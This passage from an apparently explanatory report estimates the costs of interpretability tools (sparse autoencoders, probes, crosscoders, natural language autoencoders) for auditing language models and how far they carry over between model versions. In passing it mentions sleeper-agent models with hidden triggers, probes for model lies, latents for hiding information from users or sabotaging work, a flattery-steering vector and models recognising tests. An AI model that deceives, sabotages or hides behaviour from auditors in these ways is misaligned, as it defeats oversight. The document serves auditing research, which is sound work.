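| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 134 or 537 million | 80 | 26.8 billion |
| All | | | 544 | 253.4 billion |

The cost of SAEs depends on the length of the model's activations, the size of the dictionary and the number of layers, so a model can have far more parameters without needing more expensive SAEs. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for any one token, is the biggest model but not the most expensive to cover. Its activations are only 2,048 numbers long, half the length of Qwen3.5-9B's. The Qwen Team used some of that saving to train wider dictionaries for its two mixture-of-experts models, with 64 latents for each number in the activations instead of 16.

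The Qwen Team's description of the training doesn't include a token count. If each SAE were trained on 8 billion tokens, the whole suite would take 1.2 × 10²² operations, or about 8,400 GPU-hours, and cost about $25,000. That is an average of $3,600 per model, not including the cost of collecting activations.

These sums would be minor for a large developer, but the same work can occupy a small group's hardware for months. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a comprehensive suite of SAEs "highly resource-intensive". He, Wang and colleagues used 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs to train SAEs for conversational versions of three Qwen3 models. The full set for the smallest model comes to 336 SAEs, one for each combination of 28 layers, three sites, two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity. For the 8-billion-parameter model,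 they have so far released SAEs for only the first nine layers.

### How the cost grows with coverage

A suite can cover every layer of a model and still miss most of its concepts. To find out what better coverage would cost, researchers fit scaling laws, which are formulas that relate an SAE's error to its size and the compute spent on it. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on one layer of GPT-4 and found that the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of compute followed

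error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-4's initial training. An error of 1 would be no better than guessing the average activations every time. Their runs used between about a billionth and a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Across that range the formula has the error falling from 0.41 to 0.24, for 10,000 times the compute.

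Because the exponent is so small, it takes nearly 4,000 times as much compute to halve the part of the error that compute can reduce. Nobody knows whether the formula holds far beyond the tested range, but if it does, training one layer's SAE with as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4 would still leave an error of about 0.15. Gao and colleagues call this measure of progress "arguably unprincipled" because a bigger dictionary can lower the error without making its latents more useful.

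They therefore also trained SAEs until further training stopped improving them. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Compute is proportional to latents multiplied by tokens, so it grows as the number of latents to the power 1.65. Twice as many latents need about three times the compute, and ten times as many need about 45 times. At a fixed number of active latents, larger models also needed SAEs with more latents in total to reach the same error. An examiner who keeps the total constant as models grow would save money but would probably see less of each new model.

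Both OpenAI and Anthropic concluded in 2024 that full coverage was out of reach with the methods of the time. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggested that mapping all the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of latents. If compute grows with the 1.65 power of the number of latents, going from OpenAI's 16 million latents to one billion would take about 900 times the compute, and going to one trillion would take some 80 million times. Gao and colleagues expect this relationship to break down at some point, since each latent would otherwise get less and less data. Anthropic wrote that finding a full set of features in Claude 3 Sonnet would take vastly more compute than training the model did.

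Partial coverage also loses information that affects what the model does. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the compute. An auditor who reads only the latents is therefore examining a less capable version of the model. A few million latents may still include the ones that matter for safety, but nobody could use the SAE to certify that a dangerous concept is absent.

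A developer or regulator therefore has to decide how much partial coverage to buy. Gemma Scope used 15% of training compute because it covered three sites, several dictionary sizes and about five levels of sparsity. A smaller suite could have one SAE on the residual stream at each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, with 16 latents for each number in the activation vector and 8 billion training tokens. Training these SAEs would take 8.3 × 10²⁰ operations, and running the model once to supply activations for all of them would take another 1.4 × 10²⁰. The total is about 0.2% of the compute used to train the model, which comes to about 680 GPU-hours, or $2,000.

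At that price, computing is hardly an obstacle for a model of this size. In the invented example, a tool that needed complete retraining every time was still worth having if F was below $80,000. The lean suite would cost well under that, as long as its other costs stayed low. For the largest models, the suite might not be worth having. If the same 0.2% applied to a model that cost $500 million to train, the suite would cost $1 million, and the scaling laws suggest that a suite of equal quality would take a larger share. If it had to be completely retrained for every model, the rival method in that example would then be far cheaper.

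### One SAE for several layers

Neighbouring layers often hold similar information, so training a separate SAE for each may be wasteful. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) measured how similar the layers' activations were, grouped the most similar layers and trained one SAE per group. They split the total compute into A, for collecting the activations, and T, for training one SAE. For a model with L layers and G groups, grouping reduces the total from A + LT to A + GT.

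They tried this on three models from the Pythia family. With the largest, which has a billion parameters, going from 16 SAEs to six cut the compute from 12.5 × 10¹⁸ operations to 5.8 × 10¹⁸, a saving of 54%. Working backwards from those totals, each SAE took about 0.67 × 10¹⁸ operations and collecting the activations took 1.7 × 10¹⁸. Grouping doesn't reduce the second figure, otherwise the saving would have been 62.5%. For the two smaller models the savings were 42.5% and 53%. (The cost per SAE works out at five operations per parameter per token, slightly fewer than the rule of thumb.)

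The loss in quality was moderate, with the share of variation in the activations that the SAEs failed to capture rising by about 1.5 percentage points. Ghilardi and colleagues also used the same reduced compute budget to train a smaller SAE for every layer. When they replaced the billion-parameter model's activations with the smaller SAEs' reconstructions, its error in predicting the next token rose by 8.1%, compared with 6.4% for the grouped SAEs. In automatic checks, the grouped SAEs' latents were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary SAEs. Training a single SAE for the whole model saved the most compute but gave the worst results.

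The saving may not be as large, or the loss as small, for a model a hundred times the size. If the saving did carry over, grouping would cut the cost of a suite like Gemma Scope from $130,000 to perhaps $65,000, and the owner would have fewer latents to label. Grouping lowers F but does not change the repeat share r, because grouped SAEs are still fitted to one model's activations.

### The cost of a probe

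A probe is far cheaper to train than an SAE. McDougall and colleagues note that good SAE suites remain costly in comparison. A simple probe for one layer of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights and a threshold, while one of the SAEs described above has 940 million parameters, about 260,000 times as many.

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 labelled examples, each 500 tokens long. Running the model over those 5 million tokens takes 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, or under four minutes on the same GPU, and costs about 20 cents. Fitting the probe's weights adds almost nothing. The researcher could train probes for a hundred different properties, each with its own set of examples, for about $20. More elaborate probes have more parameters, but running the model would probably still account for most of the compute.

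Labelling the training examples is the expensive part. If a person spends a minute on each one, 10,000 examples take 167 hours, or $5,000 at an assumed $30 an hour. Labelling that many for each of a hundred properties would cost $500,000, several times the estimated cost of the compute for Gemma Scope, unless another language model did the labelling. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the labelling comes after training.

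How much of a probe's cost recurs with each new model depends on what its labels describe. If they describe the text itself, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, the same examples can train a probe for the next model, and only the 20 cents recurs. If they describe what the model did, such as whether it lied in a particular answer, somebody also has to label the next model's answers, because they will be different.

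## How much of the work carries over to the next model

The repeat share r depends on what the owner does with the old SAEs when the next model arrives. Counting only computing, r is 0 if the owner uses them unchanged, 1 if the owner trains new ones from scratch, and somewhere in between if the owner trains the old ones further. Which option is good enough depends largely on how much the new model differs from the old one. A compressed copy differs least, followed by a chat version of the same base model, the next generation of the family, and a model with another architecture. Researchers have tested most of these cases, but they have measured quality far more often than cost.

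Researchers usually judge the quality of a transferred sparse autoencoder (SAE) by explained variance, the share of the variation in a model's activations that the SAE reproduces. A stricter test is whether each latent still responds to the same text as before, which an SAE can fail even when its explained variance is high.

### Compressed copies

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B by setting half of the parameters in the attention and MLP steps to zero. They chose the parameters with a method called Wanda, which multiplies the size of each parameter by the typical strength of the input it acts on and removes those with the lowest scores. They then compared several SAEs on the pruned models. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the explained variance was:

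| Site | Original SAE | Original SAE with a quarter of its own weights removed | New SAE trained on the pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 80.2% | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| MLP output | 63.1% | 63.3% | 75.0% |
| Residual stream | 86.7% | 86.7% | 88.3% |

The new SAE reconstructed the activations 1.6 to 12 percentage points better, but its latents weren't always more useful. In one test, the researchers altered latents to change one fact about a city, such as its country, and checked whether other facts stayed the same. On the MLP output, the original SAE scored 0.55 for that pair of facts and the new one scored 0.19. The new SAE may have had less training than Google DeepMind's original. Either way, anyone using the pruned Gemma model had little reason to pay for training a new SAE.

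Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, got an apparently similar result with Google DeepMind's SAE for Gemma 3 1B. The SAE missed 1.1% of the variation on the original model and only 2.4% after Wanda had removed half of the weights. They conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep using existing SAEs, at least at moderate levels of pruning.

Borobia and colleagues' other measurements make this less impressive. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Pruning raised Gemma 3 1B's perplexity from 64 to about 34,000, so the SAE was accurately reconstructing the activations of a model that could hardly predict text any more. The same pruning raised Llama 3.2 1B's perplexity only from 18 to 53. When they trained separate SAEs on the original and pruned models, 71% of the latents for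 Llama had a close match, compared with 31% for Gemma 3.

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) quantised Gemma 2 2B by rounding its parameters from 16 bits to as few as four. Duan then used one unchanged SAE to compare each latent's activity on the same 500,000 tokens before and after the rounding. A latent counted as surviving if the correlation between the two was above 0.9, and as damaged if it was below 0.5.

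| Bits per parameter | Change in perplexity | Latents that survived | Latents damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits the model predicted text slightly better than the original, but nearly a fifth of its latents no longer followed their old pattern closely. At 4 bits, a common choice for running models on home computers, only one latent in eight still did. Duan used the simplest kind of rounding and didn't test more careful methods, which may do less damage.

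The damage is fairly predictable. Duan used four statistics from the original model to predict which latents would survive at 6 bits, with an AUC of 0.97. (AUC is the chance that the method ranks a random surviving latent above a random non-surviving one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.) Of the quarter of latents with the strongest peak activity, 92% survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the weakest. Checking directly is also quick, since running both versions of the model over 500,000 tokens would take less than a minute on the GPU assumed earlier.

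### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

An SAE can lose a latent that matters for safety with no visible effect on explained variance. Suppose an SAE uses 100 latents per token, each accounting for about 1% of the variation, and one latent responds to plans to hide information from a user. If that latent is active on one token in 10,000, it accounts for about a millionth of the total variation. Losing it would lower explained variance from 86.7000% to 86.6999%.

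Some evidence suggests that rare latents survive compression better than common ones. When Borobia and colleagues removed the smallest 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents still had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. That is mildly reassuring if dangerous concepts are rare. But a match doesn't mean that a latent is important. When the researchers switched off the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched latents, one at a time, the two groups affected the model's output about equally.

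A more direct test is to keep a set of passages for each safety-relevant latent and check whether the latent still responds to them in each new model. This takes little compute, but it only covers concepts that somebody has already thought of, and it can't reveal a new concept for which the old dictionary has no latent.

### From a base model to its chat version

There is good reason to expect tools to keep working after the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat model. Research reviewed in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) suggests that this fine-tuning mostly keeps the computations a model already has and adds to them. A 2024 experiment used an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to reconstruct the chat version's activations. When the reconstructions replaced the real activations, the chat model kept 98.85%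 of its predictive performance, compared with 99.01% when the SAE was trained on the chat model itself.

The old SAE failed on a small number of tokens, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks, whose activations are unusually large. Training it on another 5 million tokens largely fixed this. Training an SAE from scratch had taken 800 million, so r was about 0.006. The adapted SAE explained 65% of the variation, compared with 69% for the one trained from scratch. The first version of Gemma 2B was an exception. Its base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly, probably because fine-tuning had changed the parameters more than usual.

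McDougall and colleagues also adapted base SAEs for the chat models in Gemma 3, training them on the chat models' own replies to prompts from two public datasets. They report that starting from the base SAEs sped up training.

The latents may still shift a little. According to Tsatsos's review, SAEs trained on the base models reconstruct the activations of chat versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 about 7 to 8% worse, and the old latents stay relevant but activate in different patterns. Anyone relying on the old labels should therefore check them first. The review also cites evidence that some methods of further training give a model a distinct mechanism for refusing requests. That change would affect the area a safety auditor cares about most, even if nearly everything else stayed the same.

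Tsatsos's own experiment tested whether probes carry over to a model's successors. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had made the reasoning model by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model.

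A probe measures activations along one direction. In the successors, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees. If nothing else had changed, a turn of 35 degrees would leave the old probe with 82% (cos 35°) of the separation between the two groups. In the DeepSeek models, the old probes kept 88 to 98%. Across all the successors, the AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of 2,474 prompts that Tsatsos had not used for training.

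AUC only measures how well the probe ranks requests. If all the scores had moved up or down by the same amount, AUC would be unchanged, but the owner would have to choose a new threshold. The probes' faults also carried over. In the second set, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful but weren't.

Reusing these probes saves almost no money, since the owner could retrain one on the same 450 labelled prompts for a fraction of a cent. Reusing a probe would save much more if its labels described a model's conduct.

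Probes don't always transfer so well. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction, applying probes trained on chat models to the corresponding base models. The AUC was only 0.72 for Mistral and 0.70 for Llama. Transfer in this direction may be harder because fine-tuning strengthens signals that are faint in the base model.

The available models trained only with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving results, had hardly changed from their base models, so Tsatsos left them out. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the DeepSeek models. That is encouraging, but leading developers probably use far more reinforcement learning on their own models, which might cause more trouble, and there seems to be no published measurement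 for those models.

### The next generation of a family

No published experiment seems to have transferred an SAE from one model generation to the next, such as from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. The nearest evidence comes from models of different sizes within one generation. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models.

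The activations of a larger model are longer lists of numbers, so an SAE for the smaller one doesn't fit. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two simple maps, one from the larger model's activations to the smaller model's and one back. Each map multiplies the activations by a table of numbers, P_down or P_up, and adds an offset. To read the larger model, they map its activations down, apply the smaller model's SAE and map the result back up. They can also build both maps into the SAE itself, which gives new tables for the encoder and decoder:

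W_enc′ = W_enc P_down

W_dec′ = P_up W_dec

With matching changes to the offsets, this makes a complete SAE for the larger model without any SAE training on it, but not a good one. For the Gemma pair, Chen and colleagues report unexplained variance of 0.21 to 0.42, and they describe the transferred SAEs as certainly worse than fully trained ones. One reason is that Gemma 2 2B's activations have only 2,304 dimensions, so the transferred latents can use at most 2,304 of Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions.

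The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point. Chen and colleagues needed 30 to 50% less compute to reach about 90% explained variance on Pythia-160M than when they started from random weights. That makes r about 0.5 to 0.7. This estimate includes the compute used to train the maps but assumes the activations were already on disk. For very small dictionaries, training the maps took more compute than it saved.

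Chen and colleagues sorted the latents for the GPT-2 pair into structural ones, such as a latent for the last comma in a list, and semantic ones, such as a latent for food. The structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while the semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. Most concepts that matter for safety are semantic, so an owner couldn't assume that a particular one had transferred well. Vectors for making Gemma answer in another language also worked well after transfer for some languages and poorly for others.

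Moving to a new generation is probably harder than moving to another size. Models of different sizes in one generation usually learn from much the same data and split text into the same tokens. The next generation may have different data, tokens and architecture. A repeat share of 0.5 to 0.7 is therefore probably optimistic for a new generation. That estimate also comes from a model less than a hundredth of the size of the largest Gemma 3.

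### Different architectures

An SAE trained on one model can't be used directly on an unrelated model, because the first number in one model's activations has nothing to do with the first number in the other's. The two models may still represent similar concepts, since both have learned to predict text written by people, and concepts such as France or flattery help with that whatever the architecture. Researchers have tried several ways of translating between the two models' representations.

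One way to carry work over between models is to train a single dictionary on several models at once, as universal SAEs and SPARC do. A universal SAE can activate different latents for each model, while SPARC adds up the latents' scores across all the models and forces every model to use the same latents. On a 0-to-1 measure of how well the latents' concepts agreed across models, *SPARC* reports 0.80 for its own method and 0.22 for universal SAEs. About 84% of SPARC's latents were active in every model, compared with 45% for the universal SAE. These tests used two image models and the text half of an image-and-text model, not large language models.

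A crosscoder likewise learns one dictionary for two models, but its main purpose is to compare them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers can use one to track concepts that change or appear between a base model and its fine-tuned version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extends the idea to models with different architectures, comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model.

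The researchers divided the dictionary into latents shared by both models and latents found in only one. They found that Qwen had a latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, Llama had one for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS-20B had one that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. They hadn't known about the last difference beforehand. They also used the shared latents to convert a vector that makes Llama flatter its user into one for Qwen. When they added it to Qwen's activations, Qwen behaved in much the same way.

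The crosscoder that compared Llama and Qwen used 131,072 latents and 100 million pairs of activations from one layer of each model. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training it takes about three GPU-hours, including running both models, and costs less than $10. It explained 82% of the variation. A crosscoder has to be trained again for every new pair of models, so r is 1, but F is small.

Reducing the number of latents an auditor has to examine may save more work. Jiralerspong and Bricken compare their approach to software developers reviewing the changes to a program instead of all of its code. If 5% of the latents belong to only one model, an auditor can start with about 6,500 instead of 131,072. Most of those 6,500 don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so the auditor would still have to sort through them. And a fault that the old model also had would appear among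 the shared latents, which the auditor isn't examining.

Probes can also transfer between architectures if researchers first translate the activations into a common form. *Rift* (2026) uses relative codes, which describe an activation by its similarity to others from the same model rather than by its raw numbers. Probes trained to detect lies in one model family and applied directly to another had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.98 across six pairings, with an average of 0.93. They also worked when the researchers used a different kind of prompt to make the model lie. But the models in these tests lied because of a prompt, and a model that deceives people on its own initiative might look different inside.

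Without such a translation, probes seem to depend on the base model. Tsatsos cites an experiment with "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger. A direction that revealed the trigger in one sleeper agent also worked on others with different hidden goals if they shared its base model, but not if they had a different one.

### The same model with a different random start

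Retraining an SAE with a different seed, the setting that determines its random start, changes many of its latents, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found with a transcoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and counted two latents as shared if their encoder weights and their decoder weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

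Many of the latents that appeared in only one SAE had clear meanings, so each training run missed some concepts that another run found. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, while longer training increased the overlap. The full title of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes the claim that functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

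Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that make the problem look less serious. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others, although they used a looser matching rule and a smaller dictionary than Paulo and Belrose. Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and other surface features.

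Taken together, the unstable latents also covered much the same region of the activation space in each run. The SAEs seem to divide that region into latents differently each time, so an auditor who relies on the label of a single latent could still be misled.

Shared seeds can also make transfer look better than it is. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped other researchers match latents between layers. Shared seeds may have raised the match rates in Borobia and colleagues' pruning experiment too. Under their strict rule, only 1 to 4% of latents matched between SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds, while 50 to 80% matched between SAEs trained on an original model and a lightly pruned one. They take the gap as a sign that they are measuring real effects of pruning,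 but using the same seed for both SAEs in each original-pruned pair, as they appear to have done, could explain part of it.

All this gives the owner of an SAE a reason to adapt it instead of starting again. Even if the model didn't change, training a new SAE for Llama 3 8B with a different seed would leave about 70% of the old labels without a matching latent. Training the old SAE further tends to keep its latents closer to where they were. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, latents that started from a transferred SAE moved less during training than those that started from random values.

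As another remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept the ones most likely to reappear and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It explained almost as much variation as an ordinary SAE. The owner would pay for several training runs at the start, which raises F, but might have fewer labels to replace later.

### Methods, code and staff skill

An owner has paid for training software and methods as well as weights. McDougall and colleagues reused the training software and most of the first Gemma Scope's training method for Gemma 3. They rescaled the activations to a standard size so that settings chosen for one layer would work for others, and used the same learning rate for every run. Other groups share code across organisations. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with SAELens, a free software library, and Gupte and colleagues used it to get existing SAEs for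 GPT-2.

This can make the repeat share for the whole project much lower than the repeat share for computing. In the earlier illustration, a suite costs $130,000 in computing and an invented $900,000 in salaries. If the next suite needs all of the computing again but only one person-year, at $300,000, it costs $430,000, so r is 0.42 even though none of the weights carried over. Halving the computing by starting from the old SAEs would lower r only to 0.35.

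Even when the weights carry over, checking them can cost money. If an old SAE fits a new model unchanged but someone spends three months confirming it, the salary comes to $75,000 and r is 0.07 instead of 0. A radical change in architecture would also make some of the code and experience obsolete, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

### Estimated repeat shares

The estimates below cover only the computing needed to train the tool. A value of 0 means an owner can reuse the old tool without further training, though some latents may no longer work.

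| Change of model | Tool | Estimated repeat share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned with Wanda | SAE | About 0 | Reconstruction holds up in small models, but some latents change |
| Quantised to 8 bits | SAE | About 0 | 99% of latents survived in Gemma 2 2B |
| Quantised to 4 bits | SAE | Not measured | Only 12% of latents survived, and the cost of adapting the SAE is unknown |
| Base model to chat version | SAE | About 0.006 | 5 million extra tokens instead of 800 million, for Mistral-7B |
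| Base model to chat or distilled version | Probe | About 0 | Four base models and eight successors, though thresholds may need adjusting |
| Heavy reinforcement learning at a leading developer | Any | Not measured | Smaller open models hardly changed |
| Smaller to larger model in one generation | SAE | 0.5 to 0.7 | Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M |
| One generation to the next | SAE | Not measured | Probably above 0.5, judging by the row above |
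| Different architecture | SAE | Not measured | Assume 1 until someone shows a saving |
| Different architecture | Crosscoder | 1 | New training for each pair, at under $10 per layer for two 8-billion-parameter models |
| Different architecture | Probe on relative codes | About 0 | Prompted lies only, across six pairings of model families |

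## What the tools find, and what reading them costs

Even when a tool fits a new model perfectly, somebody has to interpret the numbers it produces. In the break-even formula, the work of labelling a dictionary belongs to F, because nobody can use the dictionary without labels. Investigating what the labelled latents are doing in each model belongs to m. Language models now do much of both jobs for far less than people would charge, but using them saves money only if the work finds faults that would cost more to find another way.

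### Labelling the latents

The lean suite of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, which would need about $2,000 of computing, would contain 2.4 million latents. Labeling them by hand at one minute each would take 40,000 hours, or $1.2 million at $30 an hour. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a cheaper method, developed mainly at the research group EleutherAI. The software runs the model over 10 million tokens of text and records where each latent is active. For each latent, it then gives Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 40 short passages with the active tokens marked, and Llama writes a description of what those tokens have in common. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million latents, which would be about $480 for the lean suite.

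That may be slightly optimistic. The same paper's figures for checking labels imply a price of about 35 cents per million tokens. At that price, the example passages alone would cost $440 for a million latents. Either way, writing the labels costs less than training the SAEs.

Researchers can check a latent's label in several ways. In fuzzing, a language model receives the label and some passages with tokens marked, and has to pick out the passages where the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. In detection, it only has to say which passages would activate the latent. In simulation, an older method, it predicts how strongly the latent activates at every token. Embedding, which needs the least compute, uses a small model to measure how similar the label is to each passage.

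| Method | Cost per 100,000 latents with Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |
| Embedding | $50, using a small separate model | |

Fuzzing the whole lean suite would cost about $16,000 with Llama and $149,000 with Claude, or 8 and 75 times as much as the computing for the SAEs. Embedding would cost only $1,200, but it is a weak check. When people rated 81 of the labels, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with the fuzzing scores and 0.32 with the embedding scores. Labels written by Claude, the stronger and more expensive model, scored only slightly better than Llama's, although Paulo and colleagues had tuned their prompts for Llama. Both models' labels were about as good as a person's.

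These are 2024 prices, and later work hasn't always been cheaper. The figures in the 2026 paper *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* work out to about 20 cents per latent, a thousand times EleutherAI's price for writing a label. At that rate, the lean suite would cost almost $500,000 to read. The tasks differ, and presumably the language models and the amount of material processed per latent do too, so a single published figure is not a reliable basis for a labelling budget.

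Some latents are hard to label because they are rarely active. In SAEs with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% were active fewer than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% weren't active at all. With text closer to the SAEs' training data, those shares fell to 15% and 1%. An auditor looking for something unusual, such as a plan to sabotage a colleague's work, might need far more text, or text written to elicit such behavior.

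Labels also affect the repeat share. An owner who adapts an old SAE to a new model can keep the labels but should check that they still apply, and checking by fuzzing costs about 34 times as much as writing new ones. Keeping the labels therefore saves hardly any computing, but it preserves what the staff have learned about which latents matter, which is probably worth more. EleutherAI has released its labels for several SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so people who use those SAEs unchanged get the labels free.

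Reading neurons directly, as Cammarata proposes, would still require most of this work. He wants AI agents to run the experiments that test each explanation, and running them would cost money.

### Good scores for a random network

A label can be accurate and still describe nothing that the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced all the parameters with random numbers of the same average and spread, which left the models unable to predict text. They trained SAEs on these randomized models, had Llama label 100 latents from each SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained versions. In a control where each token got new random numbers every time it appeared,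 the scores fell almost to chance.

One possible explanation is that text itself has structure, which even a random network passes along. The random networks' latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, so a label like "active on the word *bank*" could be correct. In the trained models, but not the random ones, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts.

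So an auditor can't judge a suite of SAEs by its average label score. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run the same tests on a randomised copy of the model. Doing that for every layer would roughly double the cost of training the SAEs, though a few layers might be enough to expose a problem.

### When the auditor knows what to look for

A better test of a tool is whether it beats a cheaper one at a useful task. When the property to look for is known in advance, the cheaper tool is a probe, and SAEs have done badly against probes. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the two at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and the simple probes did better. A probe also costs less, at about 20 cents in computing once its examples have labels.

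The team has since moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to working directly on safety problems and measuring its progress by experiment. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and seven co-authors describe the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests was one of his influences.

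But an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong can't use a probe. SAEs were the main candidate for finding unknown problems until researchers began to translate activations into ordinary text.

### Turning activations into text

A latent's label comes from a fixed dictionary, and a reader has to combine dozens of labels to make sense of one token. The tool that Anthropic used to check Claude Opus 4.6, called a natural language autoencoder or NLA, writes a few paragraphs instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the copy of the model that writes the text the verbaliser, V, and the copy that turns it back into numbers the reconstructor, R. V receives a prompt in which an activation h takes the place of one token, and R sees only V's description. Training makes the average of

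‖h − R(V(h))‖²

as small as possible, so a description is good if it contains enough information to rebuild the original numbers.

Both copies need initial training, because a language model has not been trained on prompts containing its own activations and at first writes nonsense about them. Anthropic trained the copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages, which was enough to explain 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations. In the main stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor closely reproduce the original activation, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The finished NLAs explain 60 to 80% of the variation.

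The main stage took a day and a half on 16 H100s for a single layer of Gemma 3 27B. That is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,700 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the cost may be prohibitive for the largest models.

Reading can easily cost more than training. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens and cost $50 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Anthropic's researchers consider transcripts longer than 10,000 tokens impractical to read in full. In one experiment they read 50 random tokens per transcript, which would cost about 25 cents at the same price. A monitor that read every token would generate about 500 times as much text as the model it monitored. By contrast, a simple probe for Gemma 2 9B does a few thousand multiplications per token.

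Each NLA starts from the parameters of one model, so a model with a different architecture needs a new one. But Anthropic usually trains its NLAs from early snapshots of a Claude model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these transfer well between fine-tuned versions, although the researchers didn't study this carefully. The repeat share is therefore probably low for derivatives, though nobody has published a figure for a new generation. Anthropic has released its training code and finished NLAs for several open-weight models, so F is zero for those models.

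Other designs have lower hardware requirements. *LatentQA* describes a decoder, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. The training examples come from conversations in which an earlier instruction determines the answer. For example, if the instruction was to talk about quantum mechanics, the decoder should be able to tell from the activations that the model is about to do so. An auditor can then ask about the property that matters, but the decoder can also use the question to guess the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to answer such questions, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one model gave an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names.

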